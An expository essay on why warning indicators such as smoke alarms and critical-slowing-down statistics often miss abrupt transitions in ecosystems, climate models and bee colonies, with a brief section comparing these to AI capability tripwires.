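# Why warning indicators miss abrupt transitions, and what this means for AI tripwires

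## What a warning indicator does, and what makes a transition abrupt

A warning indicator is a measured quantity that should change before some event, early enough for people to act. For example, central banks track credit and house prices, and ecologists track the clarity of lakes. Trouble is easiest to predict when it builds in proportion to its causes. Indicators have been less reliable for abrupt transitions, which are large changes of state set off by a disproportionately small change or shock. Revolutions, financial crises and ecosystem collapses have repeatedly surprised the people whose job was to foresee them. Companies that develop advanced AI now use indicators called tripwires to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. How much to trust a tripwire depends partly on why the older indicators failed.

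### From a hidden condition to a response

A household smoke alarm illustrates the parts of a warning system. The hidden condition is a fire in a room that nobody can see. The alarm measures a proxy, the smoke that reaches its sensor, and sounds when the smoke passes an alarm level that the manufacturer has set. Somebody then has to decide whether the smoke comes from a fire or from burnt toast. If it is a fire, the response is to get everyone out.

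*Basics of early warning*, from the United Nations office for disaster reduction (UNISDR), divides the work a little differently, into knowledge of the risks, monitoring, communication and the ability to respond, but it includes the same caution that one failed part can be enough to make the whole system fail. The outcome alone does not show which part failed. A family that did not wake in time effectively had no warning, whether the smoke never reached the smoke alarm's sensor, the manufacturer had set the threshold too high, or someone had taken out the battery.

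The choice of proxy affects how much warning an indicator gives. Ionization smoke alarms respond mainly to the concentration and size of smoke particles, while photoelectric alarms also respond to the smoke's optical properties. The US standards institute, NIST (2008), compared the two types in 32 test fires. In smoldering fires, the photoelectric alarms sounded on average 2,136 seconds (about 36 minutes) before the way out became unsafe, and the ionization alarms 276 seconds before. In flaming fires, the ionization alarms sounded earlier, with an average of 177 seconds of warning against 129 for the photoelectric alarms. All the alarms met the sensitivity standard, but their warning times differed because each type measured something that one kind of fire produces early and the other produces late.

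Lead time, the interval between a warning and the event, has to be judged against how long the response takes. NIST assumed that people need between 10 and 140 seconds to leave a house. The averages above are based on an alarm in every room. With fewer alarms and the slowest escape, the ionization alarms left too little time in nine of the 12 smoldering tests, and the photoelectric alarms in 11 of the 16 flaming ones. In many of those cases the alarm did sound, so they would count as successes in a record of only whether it had sounded.

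Setting the alarm level means trading off missed events against false alarms. The US standard allows a smoke alarm to sound anywhere between 1.6 and 12.5 percent obscuration per meter. According to NIST, the rules in the 1980s let manufacturers shift their production range toward the less sensitive end to reduce nuisance alarms. Cooking would then set off fewer alarms, but some real fires would take longer to detect.

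Anyone who monitors an ecosystem faces the same choice. According to *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013), a manager can accept many false alarms if a missed collapse would be worse than all of them together. The paper recommends comparing indicators with a curve that plots, for every possible alarm level, the share of real events caught against the share of uneventful cases that raise an alarm. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. Changing the alarm level only selects a different point on the curve, so catching more events without more false alarms requires a better indicator.

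False alarms can also lead people to turn a warning device off. Cooking is the leading reason people disable their smoke alarms, according to *Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals*, from the safety-testing company UL. In a survey for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, CPSC (2024), interviewers tested the alarms in people's homes. About 99 percent of households had a smoke alarm, but an estimated 16 percent had no working smoke or carbon monoxide alarm. The share of households with alarms installed therefore substantially overstates how many are protected. Among households that believed all their alarms worked, 16 percent had at least one faulty alarm.

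### A ball in two valleys

Even when every part of a warning system works, it can give warning only if the hidden condition changes in a way that the proxy picks up before the event. This may not happen in an abrupt transition.

A rapid transition is not abrupt in the sense that matters here if its cause was comparably large. Boettiger and colleagues give the example of North American vegetation, which changed rapidly at the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold spell late in the last ice age, probably because the climate had changed just as rapidly. The harder cases are those in which the cause was small, or had been growing for years with little visible effect. In many of these cases, according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026), the system's stable state disappears when a slowly changing condition passes a critical value, the tipping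 point.

A system that can change abruptly is like a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. The ball's position represents the state of the system, such as a lake with clear water on the left and murky water on the right. The ball starts in the left-hand valley and moves without momentum, at a speed that depends only on the slope beneath it. Small disturbances push it up the side of the valley, and it rolls back. Meanwhile, conditions outside the lake, such as the fertilizer washing in from nearby fields, slowly reshape the ground. The left-hand valley becomes shallower until its floor meets the top of the ridge. The valley then disappears and the ball rolls all the way to the right, even though the last truckload of fertilizer was no larger than the ones before it.

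Hastings and colleagues point out that a system with many interacting parts, such as any real ecosystem, usually has no exact landscape of this kind, so mathematicians have to construct a substitute. A stable state can still disappear in such systems, and a single equation is enough to show this.

### The fold model

The equation is

dx/dt = r + x²

where x is the state of the system, dx/dt is the speed at which x changes, and r is the slowly changing condition. Mathematicians call this the fold, or saddle-node, model. The system rests wherever its speed is zero, so the resting points satisfy r + x² = 0. As long as r is below 0 there are two of them, x = −√(−r) and x = +√(−r).

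When r = −1, the resting points are −1 and +1. If a push moves x from −1 down to −1.1, its speed becomes −1 + 1.21 = 0.21, so x climbs back. If a push moves it up to −0.9, the speed is −1 + 0.81 = −0.19, and x falls back. The point at −1 is therefore stable, like the valley floor. The point at +1 is the top of the ridge and is unstable, because at 1.1 the speed is again 0.21, which carries x further away, and from 0.9 x falls toward −1.

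As r rises toward 0, the two resting points move closer together. They are at −0.5 and +0.5 when r = −0.25, at −0.1 and +0.1 when r = −0.01, and they meet at x = 0 when r = 0. When r is even slightly above 0, r + x² is positive for every x, so no resting point remains and x grows without limit. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) uses the same form, with μ in place of −r and a moving input added. When that input is zero, the stable state is at −√μ. Close to the tipping point, a wide class of systems that lose a stable state behaves like this equation after a change of variables, which is why much of the theory of warning indicators starts from it.

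The departure can be slow at first. Just above r = 0, the speed near x = 0 is barely more than r, so the system stays for a while near its old state. The whole passage takes π/√r, which is about 31 time units at r = 0.01 and about 314 at r = 0.0001. Hastings and colleagues note that something similar happens in ecology, and that quick action might still rescue a coral system that has already tipped. The timing of the transition is therefore somewhat uncertain, and a warning that arrives after the tipping point may still be useful.

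It is tempting to conclude that one could always repair the damage by putting r back where it was. Whether that works depends on where the ball has gone, and the fold model, which has only one valley, cannot settle it. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, study an equation with two valleys. Without its random term it reads

dx/dt = ε + x − x³

where ε plays the part of r. There are two stable states as long as ε lies between −0.385 and +0.385 (the exact limit is 2/(3√3)). Start at ε = 0 with the system in the left-hand state, x = −1. As ε rises to 0.385, the state creeps from −1 to about −0.58. A hair further and the left-hand valley is gone, and x moves to about 1.15, a shift four times as large as everything that came before. Now return ε to 0. The system settles at x = +1. Conditions are exactly what they were at the start and the state is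 not, because at ε = 0 both valleys exist and the ball is in the other one. To bring it back by changing conditions alone, one would have to push ε below −0.385, where the right-hand valley disappears in its turn.

This gap between the threshold for leaving a state and the threshold for returning to it is called hysteresis, which *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026) describes as a central difficulty in restoring ecosystems. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* explains that in PCLake, a simulation model of shallow lakes, clear water turns murky at a much higher nutrient load than the load at which it clears again. Between the two loads, a lake's state depends on its history, and one strong disturbance, such as cutting the water plants, can switch it to the other state.

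Some abrupt transitions are reversible. If ε had started at −0.5, where only the left-hand valley exists, returning it to −0.5 would have been enough to restore the old state. But missing an event is more serious when there is hysteresis, because removing the cause afterwards may not remove the effect.

A system can also leave a valley that still exists. Ashwin and colleagues distinguish three routes to a transition. In the first, slowly changing conditions carry the system across a tipping point, and its valley disappears. In a noise-induced transition, a random shock throws the system over the ridge while the valley is still there. In a rate-induced transition, conditions change too fast for the system to follow, so the landscape shifts and leaves it on the wrong side of the ridge.

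Most warning indicators are designed for a slow approach to a tipping point. They measure critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, think that fast change could also give some warning, but expect less warning before a random shock. They add that in real transitions, conditions commonly worsen gradually until a shock triggers the transition before the system reaches the tipping point.

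### Fragile systems and the date of a change

With mixtures of that kind, we can know that a system is in danger without knowing when it will change. Discussions of warning often treat these as the same thing. A system is fragile if a shock would spread far through it or if it has little safety margin left. Predicting when it will change is a separate and usually much harder task.

In the fold model, the distance from the valley floor to the top of the ridge is 2√(−r), and the height of the ridge above the floor is (4/3)(−r)^(3/2). When r goes from −1 to −0.25, the distance halves and the height drops to an eighth. Someone who could measure this would be right to call the system fragile, but they still could not predict when the transition would happen, because that depends on how fast r is moving and when the next large shock arrives, and neither is a property of the valley.

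The extinction of the dinosaurs is an extreme case. Boettiger and colleagues cite research suggesting that a changing climate had already put ecosystems under near-critical stress just before the Chicxulub meteor struck. Measuring that stress might have shown how much damage a shock would do, but no measurement of a forest could have predicted when the meteor would hit. UNISDR similarly distinguishes a hazard from vulnerability to it. Heavy rain over the open ocean harms nobody, but the same rain can kill many people in a shanty town below a deforested hillside.

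A forecast with a date lets people evacuate, while a finding of fragility gives them a reason to strengthen the system. For shifts driven by random shocks, which may be impossible to predict, Boettiger and colleagues suggest lowering the long-term probability of a shift instead. A forecast with a date can be checked when the date comes. A fragile system can survive for decades by luck, so testing a claim of fragility requires comparing many systems to see whether those rated fragile fail more often. Claims of fragility are therefore harder to refute than forecasts, which also makes it easier for the people who make them to avoid being held to account.

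### The AI tripwire

An AI tripwire has the same parts as a smoke alarm. The hidden condition is what a model is able to do, for instance whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and the proxy is how it performs in a test. The alarm level is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. People at the company decide whether the model has reached that level, and the safeguards are the response. The tripwire is the threshold together with the test and the response. It should show when to act, but it does not measure how much harm would follow if the safeguards came late or failed. The comparison with lakes and economies is loose in places. A developer builds the model it is watching and can test it again or stop work on it, while a central bank cannot do the same with an economy. A model in training also does not sit in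 a valley in any obvious sense. But a tripwire works only if the test detects the ability, testing keeps up with the ability's growth, and somebody acts on the result. The older indicators may have failed because these same assumptions did not hold.

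## Critical slowing down before a tipping point, and its record in real ecosystems

In the fold model, dx/dt = r + x², the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as r rises toward the tipping point at 0. Measuring this slowing could therefore provide a warning even if r and the location of the tipping point were unknown. Ecologists have based their best-known warning indicators on this idea. The mathematics is sound, but the indicators have performed poorly in most records from real lakes, seas and beehives.

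### From slow recovery to wider swings

Let x now stand for the system's distance from its stable state. As long as the distance is small, the pull back is proportional to x, and a system that also receives random shocks follows

dx = λx dt + σ dW

Here λ is a negative number that sets the speed of recovery, σ sets the size of the shocks, and dW is a random increment with mean zero and variance dt, independent of all earlier increments. Without shocks, a displacement shrinks in proportion to exp(λt). It halves in 0.69 time units when λ = −1 and in 6.9 when λ = −0.1. In the fold model, λ is the slope of r + x² at the valley floor. This slope is −2√(−r), so it reaches zero at the tipping point, where r = 0.

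Hardly anyone can push a lake and time its recovery. But weather and chance push it constantly, and slower recovery then leaves two traces in an ordinary record. The first is a larger variance V, the average of x². In a short interval dt the pull changes V by 2λV dt, which is negative, and the shocks add σ² dt. V settles where the two cancel out, at

V = σ²/(2|λ|)

The second trace is a higher lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between successive readings. Between readings taken Δt apart, a displacement shrinks by the factor exp(λΔt), and the shocks that arrive in that interval are independent of it. The correlation is therefore exp(λΔt). The following values are for σ = 1 and Δt = 1.

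| λ | r in the fold model | Variance | Correlation between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| −0.71 | −0.125 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| −0.5 | −0.0625 | 1 | 0.61 |
| −0.1 | −0.0025 | 5 | 0.90 |

As λ goes from −1 to −0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the correlation climbs from 0.37 to 0.90. These changes are large, but in the fold model most of the increase comes late. Halfway to the tipping point, at r = −0.125, the variance has risen by only 41 percent, and it reaches ten times its starting value only when r has covered 99 percent of the distance.

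The shocks also have to be small. The distance from the valley floor to the ridge, 2√(−r), equals |λ|, so it shrinks from 1 to 0.1 while the typical swing, √V, roughly triples. With σ = 0.01, the swing grows from 0.007 to 0.022, and the ball is still safely in its valley. With σ = 0.1, the swing would grow to 0.22, more than twice the distance to the ridge, so a shock would almost certainly have knocked the ball out of the valley before then.

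### What the method needs

Because λ can't be measured directly from a field record, analysts usually subtract the slow trend, compute the variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window, and check whether they rise. They often measure the rise with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation with time that equals 1 if every value is higher than all those before it.

The warning indicators are reliable only if conditions change slowly compared with how fast the system recovers. Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, simulated an overharvested population and took 2,500 readings before each collapse. The indicators rose significantly in about 90 percent or more of the runs with fast-responding populations, but in only about 40 percent of the runs with populations that responded a fifth as fast. Making the harvesting change eight times as fast also reduced the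 share of runs with a signal, from 100 percent to between 60 and 70 percent, partly because it left fewer readings before the collapse.

The noise must also stay the same. Doubling σ quadruples the variance even if λ has not changed, and a change in measurement can have a similar effect. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an ocean data set in which cells without measurements are filled with the 1971–2000 average. This makes the early decades look less variable than they were, and the variance rises as measurements accumulate.

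Watching two indicators helps with some of these problems, since a change in σ alone does not change the autocorrelation. It does not help if the observer has picked the wrong variable. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of juvenile fish, adult fish and their predators in which the indicators rose only when shocks hit the juveniles, and only in the juvenile counts. Someone counting adults would have seen no warning, although the population was approaching a fold.

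### The case for a general signal

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) brought this theory to a wide audience with *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. They argued that otherwise unrelated systems behave alike close to a tipping point, so researchers can look for slowing down without a model of the particular system. This was attractive because ecosystem models are rarely accurate enough to locate a tipping point in advance.

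Much of the review's evidence came from simulations. It also cited laboratory work on lasers and nerve cells, brain recordings in which the variance rose minutes before an epileptic seizure, and an analysis of eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate, all preceded by rising autocorrelation. Because that analysis included only cases in which the climate did shift, it could not show how often the signal is a false alarm. The review was more careful than some later uses of it. It said to expect both missed events and false alarms, and that even a genuine trend would leave the timing of the transition hard to predict.

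The size of the expected rise in variance is also uncertain. Scheffer and colleagues used a version of the equation in which one shock arrives between consecutive readings. The autocorrelation is the same as before, but the variance becomes σ²/(1 − exp(2λΔt)), which rises about 4.8-fold over the range in the table instead of tenfold. Slowing down raises the variance in both versions, but no particular value marks the tipping point, so it is hard to set an alarm level.

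Experiments soon showed that critical slowing down occurs in living systems. Boettiger and colleagues count two experiments, one on yeast and one on cyanobacteria, among the best demonstrations. In both, the population recovered more slowly as the experimenters moved it toward a fold bifurcation.

### Peter Lake

The most ambitious test, reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011), used a whole lake. The team set out to shift Peter Lake's food web from dominance by small plankton-eating fish to dominance by largemouth bass, which eat those fish. The lake held 39 adult bass at the start, and the team added 12 in the summer of 2008 and 30 in two batches in 2009. The bass then bred, and by late summer 2009 there were almost 1,300 young. A neighboring lake with the same weather, already dominated by bass, served as a reference.

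The researchers sampled fish, plankton and chlorophyll (a measure of algae) in both lakes every day for three summers, and floating sensors recorded chlorophyll every five minutes. They computed each indicator from the preceding 28 days of data. In 2009 and the first half of 2010, the variance of chlorophyll in Peter Lake was at times far above that in the reference lake. Its autocorrelation came close to 1, and its estimated recovery rate came close to zero. By about day 230 of 2010, the two lakes had similar levels of small fish, plankton and chlorophyll. The signals had appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

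This is strong evidence that the indicators can work outside the laboratory. The cause was known, the change was slow, and the reference lake makes it unlikely that the weather produced the signals. But the lead time is measured to the end of the transition. The food web was already reorganizing when the signals appeared, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have stopped it. Carpenter and colleagues also describe their conditions as ideal for detection. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's account, *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter conceded that such intense, continuous monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

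### The field record

In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data*, Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) tested early warning indicators on the kind of records that managers have. They analyzed 126 series of abundance data, averaging 39 years in length, for 55 groups of organisms, from algae to seabirds, in British lakes and the North Sea. They marked a turning point wherever the long-term trend changed between rising, falling and flat. They counted a warning as correct if a turning point followed within ten years.

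| Indicator | Correct warnings | False alarms | Missed events | Series with at least one correct warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance (170 cases) | 9% | 53% | 38% | 6 of 71 (8%) |
| Autocorrelation (152 cases) | 13% | 47% | 40% | 5 of 83 (6%) |

The first three percentages in each row are shares of all the cases in which there was a warning, a turning point or both. They are not error rates, because they leave out the uneventful years in which the indicator correctly gave no warning. It follows from these shares that about 15 percent of the variance warnings preceded a turning point, and about 20 percent of the turning points had a variance warning. For autocorrelation the figures are 21 and 24 percent. The team also tested whether warnings and turning points were linked more consistently than expected by chance. Of the 35 series with turning points, two showed such a link, one for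 an alga and one for pike, both in the south basin of Windermere. The pike warning came 11 years ahead, too early to count as correct under the ten-year rule.

The study's design may explain some of this failure. A fish population that stops growing and levels off has had a turning point under this definition, even though it hasn't collapsed. The study also counted both the start and the end of a rise in an indicator as warnings. Of the 161 variance signals it found, 76 were the ends of rises, which probably added to the false alarms.

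A later study, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023), identified which transitions were critical before testing the indicators. It used 18 plankton records from nine lakes in Asia, Europe and North America, with one record for plant plankton and one for animal plankton in each lake. The team counted a shift as a critical transition, meaning one through a fold, only if the plankton jumped over time, jumped again when plotted against temperature and nutrients, clustered around two distinct levels and showed signs of hysteresis. Four of the 18 records qualified. The team then took 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not from the nine lakes, and tested whether each method could tell them apart.

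The team favored the methods by first looking for the data preparation that suited each one best. Even so, the most successful approach, which pooled several species and compared each new value with all the earlier ones, had an estimated 59 percent chance of being right with monthly data and 71 percent with yearly data. The yearly estimate had a 95 percent interval from 47 to 87 percent, so it is compatible with guessing. The classic sliding window on single species did worse than chance with yearly data, at 29 percent.

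O'Brien and colleagues also tested EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained on simulated transitions. One version detected 92 percent of the transitions in monthly data, but correctly identified only 20 percent of the series without a transition. Another version, trained on rescaled data, detected 12 percent of the transitions and correctly identified 77 percent of the series without one. If a model signaled transitions at random, the two percentages would add up to 100 on average. They add up to 112 for the first version and 89 for the second. The versions differ mainly in how often they signal a transition.

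In the newest test, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues analyzed ten honey bee hives in northern Italy (*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, November 2026). Five were infested with *Varroa* mites and eventually collapsed, and five received treatment and survived. Sensors inside the hives recorded the temperature every 20 minutes. With these readings, the area under the curve was 0.53 for variance and 0.38 for autocorrelation, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With daily averages, the figures were 0.32 and 0.48. The average temperature, which can be used without any theory of tipping points, did slightly better, with 0.66 for the 20-minute readings and 0.57 for the daily averages.

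Ten hives are too few to rank the indicators reliably, but the study's simulations help explain why the indicators did so poorly. In the colony models the team examined, the healthy population shrinks to zero as the death rate of foraging bees approaches a critical value, and recovery slows as this happens. But in simulated records one year long, the team found no lasting significant signal, however often they sampled. In an idealized record of 10,000 days, the signals became significant only after about 1,600 days, which is more than four years, while infested colonies can collapse within one or two years. Temperature was also a poor proxy for the strength of the colony, since in some hives it held steady for weeks while the number of bees fell.

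### Was the indicator tested in the wrong place?

Defenders of the theory can answer that many of the shifts in these records were not tipping points. A lake may change suddenly because a sewage plant opened, or because one extreme year pushed it out of its old state, and the theory does not predict slowing down before such changes. O'Brien and colleagues make this point, and their count supports it. If only four of 18 plankton records contain a critical transition, then earlier studies were to some extent testing the indicators on shifts they were not designed to detect.

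The reply does defend the theory, since nothing in the abundance data contradicts the equation, and the signal appeared roughly as predicted in Peter Lake and the laboratory. It does much less to defend the indicator's value as a warning, because the results are also poor where the theory should apply. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, regard shallow lakes as the strongest theoretical case for slowing down among the ecosystems they review. Gsell (2016) tested four indicators on five freshwater ecosystems that had gone through sudden, persistent transitions with well-understood causes. According to Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University, none of the four had good predictive value. In the study by O'Brien and colleagues, the method with the most balanced results detected 62 to 70 percent of the critical transitions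 but correctly classified only half of the other series. If the models are right, the bee colonies also collapsed in a way that should produce slowing down.

Burthe and colleagues also replied that, in theory, the indicators rise before many gentler and reversible changes, so the lack of true tipping points should not by itself have kept them from rising. This also makes a real signal harder to interpret. Rietkerk and colleagues ran a simple model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation twice, once with a strong feedback that produces a tipping point and once with a weak one that does not. Variance and autocorrelation rose significantly in both runs. A manager who detects real slowing down, with no statistical error, therefore still cannot conclude that a collapse is coming.

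I think the strongest objection to the reply is that O'Brien and colleagues could recognize a critical transition because they had data from both sides of it. The evidence they used, two clusters of values and a trace of hysteresis, becomes visible only after the system has moved. A manager whose lake has been clear for as long as anyone has measured it has only the first cluster, and so cannot check whether the lake belongs to the class in which the indicator works. Knowledge of the mechanism can help, as it did at Peter Lake, where the researchers knew what to expect from earlier experiments and a calibrated model. But a generic signal was appealing because it would work without such knowledge.

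Scheffer has since claimed less for the indicators. When Resource reported on Gsell's results, he said that nobody can predict a shift, because chance always plays a part, and that the group now spoke of indicators of resilience instead of early warning signals. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes likewise advise ecologists to read the indicators as probabilistic evidence that resilience is changing. The more modest claim that the indicators can suggest fragility, but not forecast a shift, fits the evidence better.

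### Forecasting from variance alone

Some researchers still hope to forecast tipping points. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) argues that a high Kendall's τ proves little, since noise that grows over time can also produce one. Masuda's method, TIPMOC, instead uses the shape of the rise in variance. Near a fold, the variance grows in proportion to 1/√(−r), so it rises ever more steeply. The method fits both a straight line and a curve of this type to the variance at successive values of the changing condition. It raises an alarm when the curve fits clearly better three times in a row, and forecasts the tipping point at the value where the fitted curve goes to infinity.

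In 100 simulated runs of a system with two valleys, TIPMOC raised the alarm before the tipping point every time, and it gave few false alarms in runs without one. Its forecasts of the tipping point's location were only moderately accurate. The condition started at 0, and the true tipping point was at about 3.08. In one run, TIPMOC raised the alarm at 2.70, 88 percent of the way there, and forecast the tipping point at 3.19. That timing is about what one would expect from the table above, since the variance barely curves until then. In the runs with the earliest alarms, before 2.4, the forecast was far too low.

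The method also requires knowing which condition is changing and what its value is. The simulations provided 100 readings at each of up to 50 values of that condition, or up to 5,000 readings. Collecting that many from a lake would take 96 years at one reading a week. Sensors like those in Peter Lake could do it in under three weeks, and Gsell expects daily or hourly data to bring some progress. But readings taken much faster than the system recovers mostly repeat one another. If a lake needs a month to recover from a disturbance, three weeks of measurements cover less than one recovery, however many readings there are.

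## Transitions that arrive without slowing down

Short and noisy records explain some of the failures in lakes and beehives, but some transitions would be missed even with better data. Variance and autocorrelation depend mostly on the shape of the valley floor, where the system spends its time. Whether the system leaves the valley can depend on the height of the ridge, or on how fast the whole valley is moving. In such cases even a perfectly measured indicator may not rise, or may rise too late to help.

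### Random shocks and the height of the ridge

In a noise-induced transition, random shocks carry the system over the ridge while its valley is still intact. Let ΔU be the height of the ridge above the valley floor and σ the size of the shocks. If the ridge is high compared with the shocks, the average time until the system escapes is approximately

T = C exp(2ΔU/σ²)

Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, call this Kramers' time. The factor C depends on the curvature of the valley floor and the ridge top. In the fold model with r = −1, ΔU is 4/3 and C is π.

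Because ΔU is in the exponent, small changes in it have large effects on the average escape time. Suppose the exponent is 10. Lowering the ridge by 20 percent reduces the exponent to 8, and exp(10)/exp(8) = exp(2) ≈ 7.4, so the system escapes about seven times sooner on average.

In the fold model, lowering the ridge by 20 percent means moving r from −1 to −0.86, which reduces the recovery rate from 2 to 1.86 and raises the variance by only 8 percent. An analyst would need about 2,700 independent readings from before the change and another 2,700 from after it to distinguish this increase from chance at two standard errors. Chekroun and Lucarini treat recovery and escape risk as separate quantities for this reason.

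T is also only an average. If conditions stay the same, a system that has been in its valley for a century is no more likely to leave next year than one that arrived a decade ago. About one system in ten leaves within a tenth of T.

Records of past collapses can make it seem that even random transitions come with warning signs. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated purely random transitions and found that variance and autocorrelation tended to rise beforehand if they looked only at the runs in which a transition occurred. They cautioned against choosing historical cases by their outcome. The ecologist J. M. Drake concluded more hopefully that the pattern might help forecast random transitions.

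Boettiger and Hastings (2013) rejected this in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*. They simulated 20,000 runs of a model with two stable states and 20,000 of a model with only one, and picked out the runs with an unusually large swing. The indicators tended to rise before the swing in both models, even though the second had no other state to move to. The rise accompanies any large swing, so it is not evidence that a transition has become more likely.

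It also leaves little time to act. In a valley with a recovery rate of 1, the expected wait for a swing of size L grows as exp(L²/σ²), while the swing's duration grows only as log(L/σ). When L increases from 3σ to 4σ, the wait grows about 1,100-fold and the duration by about a quarter. Boettiger and Hastings concede that what is fast for the system may not be fast for the people managing it. In an ocean current, a swing could last long enough for someone to notice, but the system would already be climbing the ridge by then.

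Their argument applies when the ridge and the shocks stay the same. If either is changing, the risk is changing too, and one can try to measure it. Growing shocks are the easier case. Raising σ² by 25 percent also lowers the exponent from 10 to 8, but here the variance rises by the full 25 percent. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial crashes, distinguishes growing shocks from a single large shock, which comes without warning, and from constantly strong noise, which gave no consistent warning in simulations.

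A shrinking ridge is harder to detect. Arani, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Exit time as a measure of ecological resilience*, use the record to fit a model of both the pull on the system and the random shocks, then compute the average time to escape from that model. The exponent magnifies errors here too. If its true value is 10 and the analyst overestimates σ by 10 percent, the computed time will be almost six times too short. The original method relied on long, dense records, according to *Reconstructing community dynamics from limited observations*, which offers a version for short records that also estimates the uncertainty. That version gave plausible times for a group of bacteria that switches between two levels of abundance. But those bacteria have been in both valleys. If a system has never come near its ridge, the record has no readings from there, and the analyst has to extrapolate.

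Falling variance does not prove that a system is safe, either. Squeezing a valley to half its width without changing its depth makes the sides steeper, so the system recovers four times as fast and the variance drops to a quarter. But the ridge is now closer and no higher. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, show that narrowing a valley by a factor k has the same effect on escape as speeding up time by k², so halving the width makes escapes four times as frequent. They also simulated 5,000 populations that were losing territory. Variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, which anyone watching for slowing down would have taken as a sign of growing stability, yet no population lasted beyond 871 time units.

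### Change that outruns the system

A rate-induced transition happens when conditions change too fast. Ritchie and Sieber give the example of a peat soil model that has a stable state at every fixed air temperature. If the air warms faster than a critical rate, the soil can't keep up and releases a burst of carbon.

Ashwin and colleagues show how this works with a version of the fold model:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

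dλ/dt = r

In this model, λ is an outside input, such as temperature, r is the speed at which it rises, and μ is a fixed positive number. Neither λ nor r has its earlier meaning. When λ is constant, the system has a stable state at x = −λ − √μ and a ridge at x = −λ + √μ. The distance between them and the recovery rate are both 2√μ, whatever the value of λ. Raising λ therefore slides the valley to the left without changing its shape. The ball lags behind, partway up the right-hand slope, toward the ridge.

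To find out how far it lags, measure its position relative to the moving valley by setting y = x + λ. Since dy/dt = dx/dt + dλ/dt, this gives

dy/dt = y² − μ + r

The resting points satisfy y² = μ − r. When r is below μ, there is a stable one at y = −√(μ − r) and an unstable one at y = +√(μ − r). They meet at y = 0 when r = μ, and none exist when r is above μ.

When μ = 1 and r = 0.5, the ball settles at y = −0.71, which is 0.29 behind the valley floor, and follows the valley for as long as λ keeps rising. If r is instead 1.01, a ball that starts on the valley floor falls further and further behind. It has crossed the ridge after about 30 time units, when λ has risen by about 30. λ also rises by 30 in the slower run, but later, and the ball stays in the valley. No fixed level of λ is dangerous, so an alarm set at a particular level of λ could not distinguish the two runs.

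Stopping the input and timing the recovery would not reveal the danger either, because the recovery rate with λ at rest is always 2√μ. While λ is moving, however, the ball returns to its lagging position at the rate 2√(μ − r), which falls to zero as r approaches μ. The usual indicators should therefore work if the speed r increases slowly enough.

Ritchie and Sieber instead studied a short burst of change, setting μ to 1 and raising λ from 0 to 3 along an S-shaped curve. Because the burst was brief, the system escaped only if λ's peak speed exceeded 3, so the limit r = μ applies only to change that continues at a steady speed. They then set the peak speed to 2.8 and added small shocks. The autocorrelation had only just begun to rise when λ was moving fastest, and the variance rose noticeably only afterward. Escapes were most frequent about 1.5 time units after λ's speed peaked. The signal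 came before most escapes, but by no more than about three recovery times. They also calculated the indicators from the probabilities of all possible runs, whereas a real observer has one run, with only a few independent readings in so short a time.

*Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) reports that variance and autocorrelation both rose before a rate-induced collapse in a model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat northward. The model divides the ocean into a few boxes of water. But we can't tell from a run that collapsed whether the indicators would have stayed flat in one that survived.

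Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, made that comparison in a similar model. They increased the flow of fresh water into the ocean over 100 years, held it at its peak for 300 years and reduced it over 200, without crossing a tipping point. Without noise, the circulation survives this but collapses if the peak lasts 400 years. With noise, it sometimes collapses after the 300-year peak too. They compared 100 such collapses with 100 runs that survived. The recovery rate distinguished the two groups no better than chance, with an area under the curve of about 0.5, and it did even worse once the extra fresh water had stopped.

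A different indicator performed much better. It measures the system's distance from a moving boundary between states that will recover and states that will collapse, given the fresh water still to come. It was no better than chance after the first 100 years, but by year 400, when the flow began to decrease, it separated the runs that recovered from those that collapsed almost perfectly. A fixed alarm level of zero worked nearly as well as the best possible one. The saltiness of the northern Atlantic worked almost as well as an indicator, but only with an alarm level that changed over time, which the team worked out using its knowledge of how every run had ended.

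Computing the boundary requires the system's equations and the future course of the input. If people control the input, they may not have decided its future course yet. The method therefore seems better suited to comparing plans than to warning of a transition. For instance, it could be used to check whether a proposed reduction would come soon enough.

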